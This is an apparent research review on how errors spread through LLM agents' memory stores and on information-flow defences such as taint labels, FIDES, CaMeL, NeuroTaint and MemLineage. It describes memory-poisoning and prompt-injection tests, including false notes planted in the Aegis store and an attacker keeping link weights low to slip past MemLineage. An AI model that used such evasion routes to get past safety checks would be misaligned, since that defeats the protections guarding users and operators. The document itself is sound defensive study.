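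Larger models did not avoid the problem. Starting from nine false records out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted less than half. Newer models have since replaced both. The errors are understandable, because someone who knows nothing about a company has good reason to believe seven or eight matching reports of its revenue. The runs show that a capable model can't correct a memory when it has no other information, but not that it would spread a rare error, since neither model had a run that started mostly clean.

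The researchers then used real facts, the capitals of 36 places, with another real capital as the false answer. Comparing each run's copy rate for a lone false record with the 12.5% threshold correctly gave the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs that began with one false record out of ten. However, each copy rate came from the same run it was meant to predict, so this is closer to a consistency check than a forecast. Only about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false, so someone who always predicted a fall could have been right up to 341 times.

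Knowing a fact partly protected the models. When every record they saw was false, they repeated the false capital 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Even when nine out of ten starting records were false, only about 17% of the runs ended mostly false. For the two models in those runs, Granite and Ministral, 70% and 82% of runs about invented companies had ended mostly false. Much of what an agent stores, such as an invoice total or a user's deadline, is more like an invented company's revenue than a capital city because the model has no independent knowledge of it.

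### Storing only what the majority supports

A natural way to check the content of a new answer is to compare it with the records already in memory. Chen and colleagues tested a strict version that stored an answer only if it agreed with most of the records the agent had just retrieved.

When one record in ten was false at the start, this gate helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When nine in ten were false, it made all five worse. On the three companies tested, the models' average share of false records at the end ranged from 15% to 97% without the gate, but was about 99.3% for every model with it. In a repeat with seven new companies, three models that had averaged 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate all reached 99.4% with it.

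The gate did this by blocking corrections. An agent that sees six false records and two true ones may still give the right answer, as Gemma usually did. But the gate keeps that answer out of the memory because it contradicts the majority of the records. A model's ability to recover then makes no difference, which is why such different models had the same result. The agreement among the five models is therefore one finding rather than five independent confirmations.

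This is a weakness of checks that compare notes only with each other. They push the memory further towards whatever claims most of its notes already contain. The result doesn't apply to a check against the original source, and may not apply to more elaborate filters such as ConsistencyGate, which queries the model several times with the same question before storing an answer. But anyone who uses a majority check needs a separate reason to believe that most of the memory is true.

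### Labelling records by source

The researchers also marked each record with its source, without blocking anything. They predicted that this would help at least four of the five models when the memory started out mostly false, but only two improved. With the labels, the rate of repeating falsehoods fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another.

To find out why, the researchers varied how well the labels matched the truth. Correlated labels correctly separated true records from false ones, while anti-correlated labels indicated the opposite. For a scrambled version, the researchers shuffled the labels, so the agent saw the same words but they carried no information. All five models ended with the fewest false records under the correlated labels, more under the scrambled ones, and the most under the anti-correlated ones.

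The scrambled labels led to a false share of 86%, compared with an average of about 50% for the same three companies without any labels. The midpoint between the best and worst versions was 66%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a meaningless label takes up space and prompts the model to make a judgement about each record that the label can't support.

From these three versions, the researchers proposed a simple rule that the false share falls steadily as labels match the truth more closely. They then tested it with two new versions in which the labels were partly right or partly misleading. None of the five models followed the predicted order. In every model, scrambled labels did more harm than partly misleading ones, which the rule can't explain, and the researchers withdrew the claim. The results support only the narrower finding that a label made no consistent difference unless it correlated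 with the truth. The exact relationship between label accuracy and the false share is unknown, and three companies per version is a small sample. The paper also doesn't give the wording of the labels, which could greatly affect how a model reads them.

An ordinary label of origin is of little help in this loop. It can separate the ten original records from the answers the agent added later, but it doesn't show how many of the originals are true. If nine are true, trusting them over the agent's answers is a good policy. If nine are false, the same policy keeps the errors and discards any corrections the agent has made. The agent's own answers are about as accurate as the records it happens to read allow.

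The majority gate relies on most records being true, much as the label relies on the trusted origin being mostly true. These experiments don't show a general advantage for either when there is no attacker, but they do show that both need a fact from outside the memory. The correlated label had one only because the researchers knew the right answers and assigned the labels to match.

### Adding true records early

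An agent can bring in such outside facts by going back to a reliable source. Chen and colleagues simulated this by starting with a memory in which nine out of ten records were false, then adding a fixed number of true records at the start, at even intervals or at the end. Without added records, 47% of runs ended with a mostly false memory. The table shows the share for runs with added records.

| True records added | At the start | At even intervals | At the end |
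|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Early records worked best each time, and adding 45 records at the end had no effect by this measure. Each figure rests on only 15 runs, and an accidental repeat of the middle row changed two of its figures by one run each. But the same order appeared in a larger experiment with 220 runs per condition and 45, 75 or 120 added records. The benefit was smaller than the researchers had predicted. Adding 15 records early lowered the share of mostly false runs by 27 percentage points compared with adding none, short of the target of 33.

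Part of the reason is dilution. Adding a true record to a memory of $n$ records multiplies the false share by $n/(n+1)$. Adding fifteen true records to a memory of ten reduces the false share to 10/25, or 40%, of its previous value. Adding them after the memory has grown to 145 records reduces it only to 145/160, or 91%. Early records also change what the agent reads, and so what it writes, for the rest of the run.

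For an agent with many facts in memory, "early" presumably means soon after it first records a particular fact. Checking a new note against its source before the agent reuses it should therefore help more than a thorough audit months later.

In another intervention, which used no outside information, the researchers replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. This had no clear effect. When the memory was mostly true, the change helped or did no harm in four of five models, although for one of the three companies this held in only three models. When the memory was mostly false, one model did worse and the other four showed no clear change.

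### Retrieval and the kind of error

The experiments so far picked records at random, but memory software normally ranks records by their similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues repeated the loop with similarity ranking, using two models and ten companies each. When one record in ten was false at the start, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, it rose from 93% to 100%.

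The difference comes from repetition. The question is about the company's revenue but doesn't contain the number, so the ranking has almost no basis for preferring a true record to a false one. However, it tends to return the same records each time. In a preliminary test, it returned the same eight records on 59 successive steps. The agent therefore kept giving the answer those records supported, and the memory moved further in the direction it had started. A keyword-based ranking had a similar effect because it scored all the records on the topic equally and returned the oldest ones.

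This mostly helps an agent that starts with accurate records, because a lone error rarely spreads, but it hurts an agent whose first few records about a fact are wrong. It also means that the percentages from the random draws, including those for the gate and the labels, don't carry over directly to ordinary memory software.

Removing duplicates made a mostly true memory more likely to end mostly false. When the software showed the agent only one record for each distinct number, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 53% to 90%. This hid the fact that nine records supported one number and only one supported the other. The software also filled the remaining places with irrelevant records, which may have contributed to the increase.

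The small size of the error, by contrast, doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers started some runs with three different false numbers instead of one. When each differed from the truth by one digit, 87% of runs ended mostly false. When the numbers were far apart, 97% did. One of the false numbers usually came to dominate as the agent copied it. When runs started with three false capitals instead, only 7% ended mostly false, which again suggests that the model's prior knowledge matters more than the size of the error.

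### Memories that overwrite their records

The limit of 159/160 assumes that the memory only grows. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists its own system and MemGPT's raw log as designs that only add records, while Mastra rewrites its log and loses the earlier version.

Keeping every record helps because the truth remains available. Chen and colleagues built memories in which 90% of the records were false and had four models answer from eight separate random draws. A single answer was right about 18% of the time on average, but at least one of the eight was right in 69% of cases. An agent's score can therefore fall because its answers have become inconsistent, even though the correct information is still recoverable. Overwriting records can permanently remove that information, but it can also remove errors.

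*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a memory of this second kind. The system keeps at most four records for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failure that has proved most useful, and the latest failure. Records from new runs replace old ones.

Suppose that at each update a correct record becomes wrong with probability $a$, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability $c$. If $p$ is the long-run share of wrong records, it has to stay the same from one update to the next:

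$$p = (1-c)\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

If updates spoil 2% of correct records and repair a share $c$ = 18% of wrong ones, the memory settles at 10% wrong, whatever it contained at the start. A wrong record lasts $1/c$ updates on average, or between five and six in this example. If $c$ is zero, the share of wrong records rises to 100%.

This differs sharply from the two outcomes in the loop that only adds records, partly because of overwriting and partly because the formula assumes that $a$ and $c$ stay constant. If an agent copies the errors it reads, $a$ will rise as the memory gets worse, and the memory could again spend long periods near one of two levels. Yang and colleagues did not measure either rate. Doing so would require running the same tasks with and without particular records.

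In a test of how well RoMeRL removes bad records, 10% of the records from the first round of command-line tasks had their useful content blanked out. Their titles were kept so that the agent would still retrieve them. After ten rounds, blank records made up 0.15% of RoMeRL's memory and 1.02% of the memory of MemRL, a similar system that keeps a record of every run. Most of the drop in MemRL could be due to its memory growing, since 10% of the first round is about 1% of ten equal rounds. The agents' success rates in the last round were closer, at 82.0% for RoMeRL and 79.2% for MemRL. The test also used blank records, which are easier to recognise as useless than records with a plausible wrong number.

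Unlike the agent in Chen and colleagues' loop, both systems received feedback after each task on whether it had succeeded. They used this feedback to score the records the agent had retrieved. The score can mislead because every retrieved record gets the same credit, so a useless record that often appears alongside good ones will look useful. Yang and colleagues prove that more data makes this misleading score more precise without correcting it. When they changed MemRL to try neglected records more often, a blank record received credit for a success an average of 7.2 times, up from 3.7.

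## How origin labels are attached and passed on

The helpful labels in Chen and colleagues' experiments depended on knowing the right answers. A working agent's runtime doesn't have those answers, so it needs a rule that gives each new text a label based on the labels of the texts it came from. Security researchers have developed such rules for ordinary programs since the 1970s.

### Ranking trust and combining it

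In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security classes in a lattice. This is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join and written $\sqcup$. The simplest lattice for trust has two labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted. By the usual convention, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also follows, $T$ lies below $U$, so a higher label means less trust. Joining $T$ with $T$ gives $T$, and any join that includes a $U$ gives $U$. If a text $y$ comes from the texts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, its label is

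$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_k)$$

A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. If an agent summarises a company's own invoice together with an anonymous web page, the summary is untrusted, even if nearly all of it came from the invoice.

Security researchers call this kind of trust "integrity". Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, set out an integrity model in 1977. In one version, a process that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything more trusted. Under this rule, an agent that read a stranger's email would drop to the email's trust level and could no longer change more trusted data.

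The same mathematics works for secrets, where labels can hold more detail. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a label can be the set of people allowed to read a document, and the join of two labels is the overlap between their sets. If a summary combines one document for Ann and Ben with another for Ben and Carl, only Ben may read it. An origin label could similarly list all of a note's sources, with the join as the union of the lists. This would take more space than a single mark, but it would show which user or document was involved.

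### Following a mark through a program

Dynamic taint analysis applies the joining rule while a program runs. A source is a point where outside data enters the program, and a sink is an operation that could do damage, such as sending an email or running code. The tracker marks data from a source as tainted, passes the mark to whatever the program computes from that data, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sink.

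*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) cites TaintDroid, a 2010 tracker for Android phones, as a typical example. Trackers of this kind can follow individual values and memory locations because each program instruction has definite inputs. When a program adds two numbers, the sum inherits marks only from those two numbers.

Data can also affect a result without being copied into it. Suppose a program makes a payment only if an email contains the word "urgent". The payment contains no part of the email, but whether it happens depends on the email. To catch this, a tracker gives the condition's label to everything the program does because of it.

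Under the joining rule, marks only accumulate, so a system needs a way to remove them. Endorsement raises the trust level of a piece of data after a check, such as confirming that a web form's date field contains a date. The equivalent for secrets is declassification. Without enough endorsement, so much data carries a mark that the mark no longer helps distinguish trusted data from untrusted data, a problem called over-tainting or label creep.

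### Why a language model breaks exact tracking

A call to a language model takes the whole context as one input, and any word of it may influence any word of the output. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) points out that this can happen by accident as well as by attack. Cai and colleagues describe two problems for a tracker. The model may paraphrase or translate a text, so searching for the original words finds nothing. It may also use a text to decide what to do next, and that decision happens inside the model's weights, where there is no "if" statement to inspect.

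The cautious solution is to label the output with the join of the labels on everything in the context. This never misses an influence, but it counts many that did not occur, because it treats every use of a text as a dependence on it. Wang and colleagues separate the two relations. A step *uses* a text if it had the text as an input, which the runtime can log. A step *depends on* a text if its arguments or behaviour would have been different without it. Establishing dependence takes more than a log, such as a rerun with the text removed.

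Some researchers track how much of the input reaches the output, rather than only whether any does. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a call to a language model as a channel that may preserve all, part or none of its input. For example, a translation preserves nearly all of it, while a yes-or-no answer preserves very little. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numerical representation of one stretch of the input and measures how much the output probabilities shift. A small shift means little information flowed from that stretch.

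### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Several designs keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the agent's actions. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), an early example, labels information as trusted or untrusted and blocks untrusted information during planning. The label depends on the tool as well as the data. For example, the email-sending tool's output counts as trusted because it only confirms that the message was sent.

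The programmer Simon Willison suggested a related arrangement in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, build on this pattern.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before receiving any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and records where each variable's value came from and who may see it. Each step of the program specifies its inputs, which restores much of the exactness of ordinary taint tracking, and only calls to the quarantined model remain opaque.

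FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual loop in which a planner model picks one action at a time. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the tool that reads the email returns the text with an untrusted label. Adding this text to the context would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the planner needs a detail, such as the amount, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format. Before any consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels involved against a policy.

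Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with hidden attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement, because hiding untrusted text left it free to take more actions. Hiding text is harder when the agent has to read it before choosing its tools, as when a user asks it to do everything on today's to-do list.

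The fixed format is a form of endorsement. An answer that has to be a number can't contain a hidden command, so the format protects the planner from instructions. But these systems are far from detecting drift. If the quarantined model misreads €4,718 as €4,118, it still returns a valid number.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends this approach to programs that the model writes during a run, and tracks labels even when a value affects the result only through a condition. Its guarantee is probabilistic because a model's output is partly random. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach across requests by storing labelled results that later plans can retrieve. A plan that combines a trusted report with an untrusted web search becomes tainted.

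*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) applies the joining rule to an agent's own summaries. Its system, FlowSeal, protects private records. When the agent summarises two of them, FlowSeal registers the summary as a derived record, and sharing it requires permission for both originals. To avoid blocking every message that follows, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and can declare the text safe based on its content. The system's formal guarantee holds unless that model wrongly clears a message.

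### How taint spreads through a store of notes

Over-tainting can spread when an agent writes new notes from old ones. Suppose the invoice agent retrieves eight notes to write an update on a supplier, seven from the company's accounts and one from a web page about exchange rates. The agent writes only that the supplier has been paid. The web page contributed nothing to the update, but the joining rule still labels the update untrusted, along with every later note for which the agent retrieves it.

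Now suppose that a share $u$ of a large store is tainted and each new note reads $k$ notes at random. A new note stays clean only if all $k$ are clean, so it is tainted with probability

$$h(u) = 1 - (1-u)^k$$

With $u = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, this is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so more than half of new notes are tainted when a tenth of the store is.

This also raises the tainted share for the next note. If the store holds $n$ notes and never deletes any, the expected change in the tainted share is $(h(u) - u)/(n+1)$, by the same reasoning as for false records in the copying loop. When $u$ is between 0 and 1 and $k$ is at least 2, $(1-u)^k$ is smaller than $1-u$, so $h(u)$ is larger than $u$ and the tainted share keeps rising towards one.

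For a large store, the climb can be worked out by treating growth as continuous. If the store starts with $n_0$ notes and a clean share $v_0$, the clean share when it has grown to $n$ notes is approximately

$$v(n) = \left[1 + \left(v_0^{-(k-1)} - 1\right)\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{k-1}\right]^{-1/(k-1)}$$

Starting from 1,000 notes, of which 10% are tainted, and reading eight at a time gives these figures:

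| Notes in the store | Tainted share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,200 | 20% |
| 1,500 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 90% |

Of the 9,000 notes added by the end, only about 88 are clean. Real stores will differ, partly because the agent also takes in new trusted material and because retrieval favours similar notes, which would make taint spread through one subject before it reached another.

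*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related case without a language model. Groups of agents carried out tasks of up to 20 tool calls, and each agent kept the highest label it had encountered. The labels marked secrecy instead of distrust, but they combined by the same rule. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, reduced the spread. None of these measures could stop it, because the simulation never removed a label.

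The other option is to pass on a mark only when the tainted text seems to have had enough influence. Let $q$ be the probability that a tainted note scores above the chosen threshold and passes on its mark. The chance that a new note is tainted becomes

$$h_q(u) = 1 - (1 - qu)^k$$

When $u$ is small, this is about $kqu$. The tainted share grows from a low level only if $q$ is greater than $1/k$, which for eight notes is 12.5%. This is the same limit as for an agent that copies a lone false record. Below it, the tainted share shrinks towards zero as the store grows. Above it, the share settles at an intermediate level:

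| Chance that a tainted note passes on its mark | Long-run tainted share |
|---|---|
| 12.5% or less | Towards 0% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | Over 99% |
| 100% | Towards 100% |

A threshold can therefore keep labels usable, but in a store like this one it has to discard most marks. If the score is unreliable, notes derived from a bad source will also lose their marks.

### Judging influence with a model

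NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, estimates influence after a run has finished. It takes the log of the run and a list of which tools count as sources and sinks, and returns a set of paths from sources to sinks, each with a confidence score.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of the run. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even in a later session. At each sink, NeuroTaint then runs four tests. The first checks for a random code that NeuroTaint added to the source text. The second checks for wording shared by the source and the text at the sink. The third converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar they are. The similarity threshold is normally 0.60, with a stricter threshold of 0.85 for text from memory. The fourth repeats this comparison with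 small parts of the source, in case the relevant passage is in a long document.

Even if all of these fail, the source may still have influenced the choice of action. NeuroTaint replaces the source text with neutral text, such as a message that a search found nothing, and has a model predict whether the agent would have made the same call. The model also estimates its own confidence in that prediction.

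To test the system, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, the source and the sink may both appear, but nothing passes between them. They compared the system with a detector based on FIDES that largely treats a path from source to sink as evidence of a flow.

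| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with wording preserved | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow with rewording | 45 | 37 | 34 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| No flow, ordinary cases | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
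| No flow, but the model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The FIDES-based detector flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one. This over-tainting meant its flags gave almost no information about whether a flow had occurred. The comparison isn't a fair test of FIDES itself, which aims to block unsafe actions rather than trace influence.

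NeuroTaint's own score also calls for some caution. Its developers designed the benchmark around the types of flow that the system looks for. They also raised the similarity threshold to 0.95 under what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies covered the scenarios without a flow, part of the low false-alarm count comes from that setting. In addition, each scenario's design determines the correct answer, regardless of what happens in a given run. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often refused the suspicious action, in which case there may have been no flow to find.

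For drift, the most informative result is the row on shared topics, where NeuroTaint flagged every scenario. An agent's notes about one supplier all share a topic, so a similarity score may connect each note to every invoice from that supplier. The score also can't distinguish an accurate copy from an inaccurate one. "Invoice total €4,118" closely resembles "Total €4,718", so NeuroTaint could correctly trace the note to the invoice without detecting that the amount was miscopied.

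### Weighted links between notes

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, put the threshold into the memory itself. Their system, MemLineage, stores each note with links to its parents, the notes that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link from a parent $p$ to a new note $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external material. A new note takes the worst level among its strong parents, those with a weight above a threshold $\tau$:

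$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A cryptographic signature protects the stored record against later changes. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the labels of the notes that justify it.

There are three ways to set the weights. The crudest is to give every note in the context a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the classical rule. Another is to have a second model score each parent's influence. The third is to take the weights from an open model's attention values, which record how much the model drew on each part of its input.

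Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of notes in which every link's weight is above the threshold. In one test, they assumed that a judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before, so the weights run 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The label disappears at the third step with a threshold of 0.5 and at the fifth with a threshold of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, it survives all five steps, but weak and possibly irrelevant links also pass it on. A threshold chosen from single-step summaries will therefore be too high for an agent that summarises its own summaries.

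These weights came from a script rather than a model. The main experiments used the crude method, in which every parent counts fully, and Ouyang and Hou left the attention method for later work. MemLineage blocked all three kinds of simulated attack, but this is little evidence about whether weighting works.

MemLineage was tested on 13 legitimate actions, set up so that the context contained both trusted and untrusted material. It completed nine, while a rule that distrusted the whole context allowed none. MemLineage applied separate rules to each detail of an action. For example, the recipient of a payment could come from a trusted bill but not from an outside to-do list. In some cases the software replaced an attacker's value with the trusted one. The improvement came from tracking which value went where, much as CaMeL does with its variables.

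By default, MemLineage labels a note as trusted if it has no strong parent. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this by keeping every weight low. In one of their tests, an untrusted parent's weight was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.3, and the forbidden action went ahead.

The default is at least as much of a problem when there is no attacker. If none of the model's inputs influenced a note, the model may well have made it up, yet the note would receive the best label. Operators can instead distrust such notes by default. But in the tests, a strict version that refused sensitive actions based on such notes also refused one of the four harmless tasks, in which the agent followed a reminder the user had stored directly.

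### Mistakes made with trusted inputs

All of these rules calculate a note's label from the labels of its inputs, regardless of how well the model handled those inputs. A careful summary of the company's accounts and a garbled one are therefore both labeled trusted.

In the formula for spreading taint, $h(u)$ is zero when $u$ is zero. In a store built only from trusted sources, every note therefore stays trusted however many mistakes the agent makes, and a detector that flags untrusted notes will flag nothing, giving it a recall of 0%. Taint labels can help with drift that enters from a less trusted source, as in background reading, but not with drift that the agent produces itself. Costa and colleagues mention in passing that even when all data is trusted, models make mistakes, such as misreading what the user wants, and that these can have consequences similar to those of an attack.

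To cover such mistakes, the label has to include the kind of step that produced the note. Existing systems already record parts of this. *SPA* gives tool calls and calls to the quarantined model separate forms in its plans, and each has to state why the agent takes the step and what the result denotes. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* classifies model calls by how much of the input they preserve. For an agent's notes, four kinds would cover most cases:

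| Kind of step | How the runtime can confirm it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Find the exact words in the source | Wrong passage, or an old version |
| Computed | Check the log of the tool that did the calculation | Wrong inputs or wrong formula |
| Summarised | Rely on the model's account or another model's judgement | Lost conditions, added certainty |
| Inferred | Rely on the model's account or another model's judgement | A connection the source doesn't contain |

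The first two are more dependable than the others because ordinary software can confirm them. If the agent writes "Invoice total €4,118" and marks the figure as quoted, the runtime can search the invoice for that figure. If the figure isn't there, the note loses the label. This is a small content check, but it doesn't require a model or knowledge of the correct total.

The distinction between summarising and inferring is harder to enforce. The agent that linked a user's move to Boston with a new job would probably have called its note a summary, and an agent's own label is weak evidence of which it did. A cautious system could treat all text written by a model as inferred unless it passes the test for a quotation, but it would then distrust nearly every useful note again.

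If each note inherits the worst label among its inputs, one inferred note would spread its label through the store just as a tainted note would. Recording the kind of step, such as quoting or summarising, on each link from a note to its source avoids this. A note's label might then read "quoted from note 12, which summarises the March invoice", keeping the note's own step separate from those of its ancestors.

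From such links the runtime can also count the model-written steps between a note and the original material. If $m$ is that count, then

$$m(y) = \max_i m(x_i) + s$$

where $s$ is 1 if the model summarised or inferred the new note and 0 if it was an exact quotation or a logged calculation. Original documents have a count of zero. A summary of an invoice has a count of 1, and a summary of that summary has a count of 2, even if every source is fully trusted. Whether notes with higher counts are in fact wrong more often has to be measured. Unlike taint, though, the count falls again without anyone's endorsement. If the agent goes back to the invoice and quotes the total directly, the new note has a count of zero.

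## How much a label of origin says about truth

A label such as "derived" doesn't prove that a note is wrong, but it changes the odds. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For a note with origin $O$,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid O)}{P(\text{correct}\mid O)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{P(O\mid\text{wrong})}{P(O\mid\text{correct})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the share of wrong notes that have a given origin divided by the share of correct notes that have it. If 30% of wrong notes and 10% of correct notes came from web pages, the ratio is 3, and learning that a note came from the web triples the odds that it is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that labels made no consistent difference unless they correlated with the truth.

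### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has 1,000 notes. It copied 400 of them, and 1% of those are wrong. It derived the other 600, and 10% of those are wrong. The store therefore holds 64 wrong notes, 60 of them derived, and 936 correct notes, 540 of them derived. The likelihood ratio of the label "derived" is

$$\frac{60/64}{540/936} \approx 1.6$$

This raises the probability of an error from 6.4% for any note to 10% for a derived one.

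Now suppose a content check catches 60% of wrong notes and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, whatever their origin. Its likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12. The agent's developers could use the label, the check or both:

| Rule | Content checks needed | Errors caught, of 64 | Correct notes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every derived note | 0 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Check every note | 1,000 | 38 | 47 | 45% |
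| Check only derived notes | 600 | 36 | 27 | 57% |

Checking only the derived notes misses about two more errors than checking everything, but it needs 40% fewer checks and raises fewer false alarms. The two likelihood ratios multiply here because the check works equally well on both kinds of note. In practice, the check may work less well on derived notes, where an error can be a lost condition instead of a wrong digit.

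A label of origin is better evidence that a note is correct than that it is wrong. Copied notes make up 6% of the wrong notes and 42% of the correct ones, so the label "copied" lowers the odds of an error by a factor of nearly seven. A label that applies to much of the store is never strong evidence of error. More than half of the correct notes are labeled "derived", so that label would raise the odds of an error by a factor of only 1.7 even if copied notes were never wrong.

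If half of the derived notes were wrong, flagging all of them would catch 300 of 304 errors at 50% precision, while a content check on them would catch 180 at 92% precision. Whether flagging them all is worthwhile depends on how many more correct notes it flags for each additional error it catches. In the original example, it catches 24 more errors than the content check and flags 513 more correct notes, or about 21 per additional error. With half the derived notes wrong, it would catch 120 more errors and flag 285 more correct notes, or 2.4 per additional error.

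Two or three unnecessary rereads of an invoice per error are a reasonable price, but deleting every flagged note would lose 300 correct ones. In general, flagging every note of one origin is better than flagging none if

$$e \cdot C_{\text{miss}} > (1-e)\cdot C_{\text{false}}$$

where $e$ is the error rate for that origin and the two costs are those of a missed error and of a false positive. With $e$ at 10%, a missed error has to cost more than nine times as much as a false positive. With $e$ at 50%, it only has to cost more.

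A finer label could do better without such a high error rate. Suppose 100 of the 600 derived notes are summaries of earlier summaries and contain 40 of the 60 errors. Flagging those 100 notes would catch 40 errors at 40% precision, close to the content check's 38 errors at 45% precision, without reading any notes. This is the best argument for counting the model-written steps behind each note, but it holds only if errors are concentrated in summaries of summaries.

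### How often derived notes are wrong

Measured error rates for derived notes cover both versions of the example. The benchmark *HaluMem* (2025) tested the notes that five memory systems extracted from long conversations with simulated users. The error rate ranged from 38% to 74% among all extracted notes, and from 8% to 18% among only those that matched something the system was supposed to remember. The conversations included false remarks by the assistant that the user never confirmed, which makes the test harder than ordinary use, and the systems date from 2025.

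Training can lower this error rate considerably. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to update its memory more carefully. Compared with the best earlier system on each measure, their agent corrupted existing notes 79% less often and added unsupported content half as often. If a similar improvement cut the error rate of the derived notes in the example from 10% to 2%, the precision of flagging them all would also fall to 2%. This kind of label therefore becomes a less precise detector of errors as the agent makes fewer of them.

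Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the error rate of copied notes in the same store, which *HaluMem* doesn't provide. Developers who want to rely on origin would have to sample both kinds of note from their own agent and check them by hand.

### Ranking memories by trust

Origin can also affect which notes an agent retrieves. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company released. Aegis gives each note a trust level based on the channel it came through, and ranks notes from trusted channels higher in searches.

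The test used LongMemEval, which hides the evidence for each question in a long chat history. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate note, about 250 per question, and retrieved 15 of them for a model to answer from. For each of 120 questions, another model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in ordinary language. For a user with 20 Spotify playlists, for example, it wrote that the user had 15. The 360 false notes made up 1.2% of the store. They were labeled "untrusted", while the genuine conversation was labeled "internal".

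With the trust ranking off, accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A false note ranked first for every question. False notes made up a fifth of the retrieved text, which means the system retrieved all three false notes for each question.

Aegis also screens each note before storing it, but it refused none of the 360. In its strongest configuration, the screening caught 83% of hidden commands in tool results and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious-sounding words. But it checks for commands, leaked secrets and malformed input, and a wrong playlist count is none of these. Karunanidhi concludes that recognising a false statement generally requires information from outside the text. Some of that information was already in the store, which also held the genuine conversations, but none of the four screening stages compares a new note with existing ones. The result therefore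 shows the limits of scanning for dangerous content, but not how well comparing notes would have worked.

### Why the original weight did nothing

Aegis ranks notes by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust} + \text{smaller terms}$$

Similarity measures how closely the note matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for internal notes and 0 for untrusted ones. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted note outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity, $\Delta$, outweighs its disadvantage in trust:

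$$w_s\,\Delta > 0.7\,w_t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

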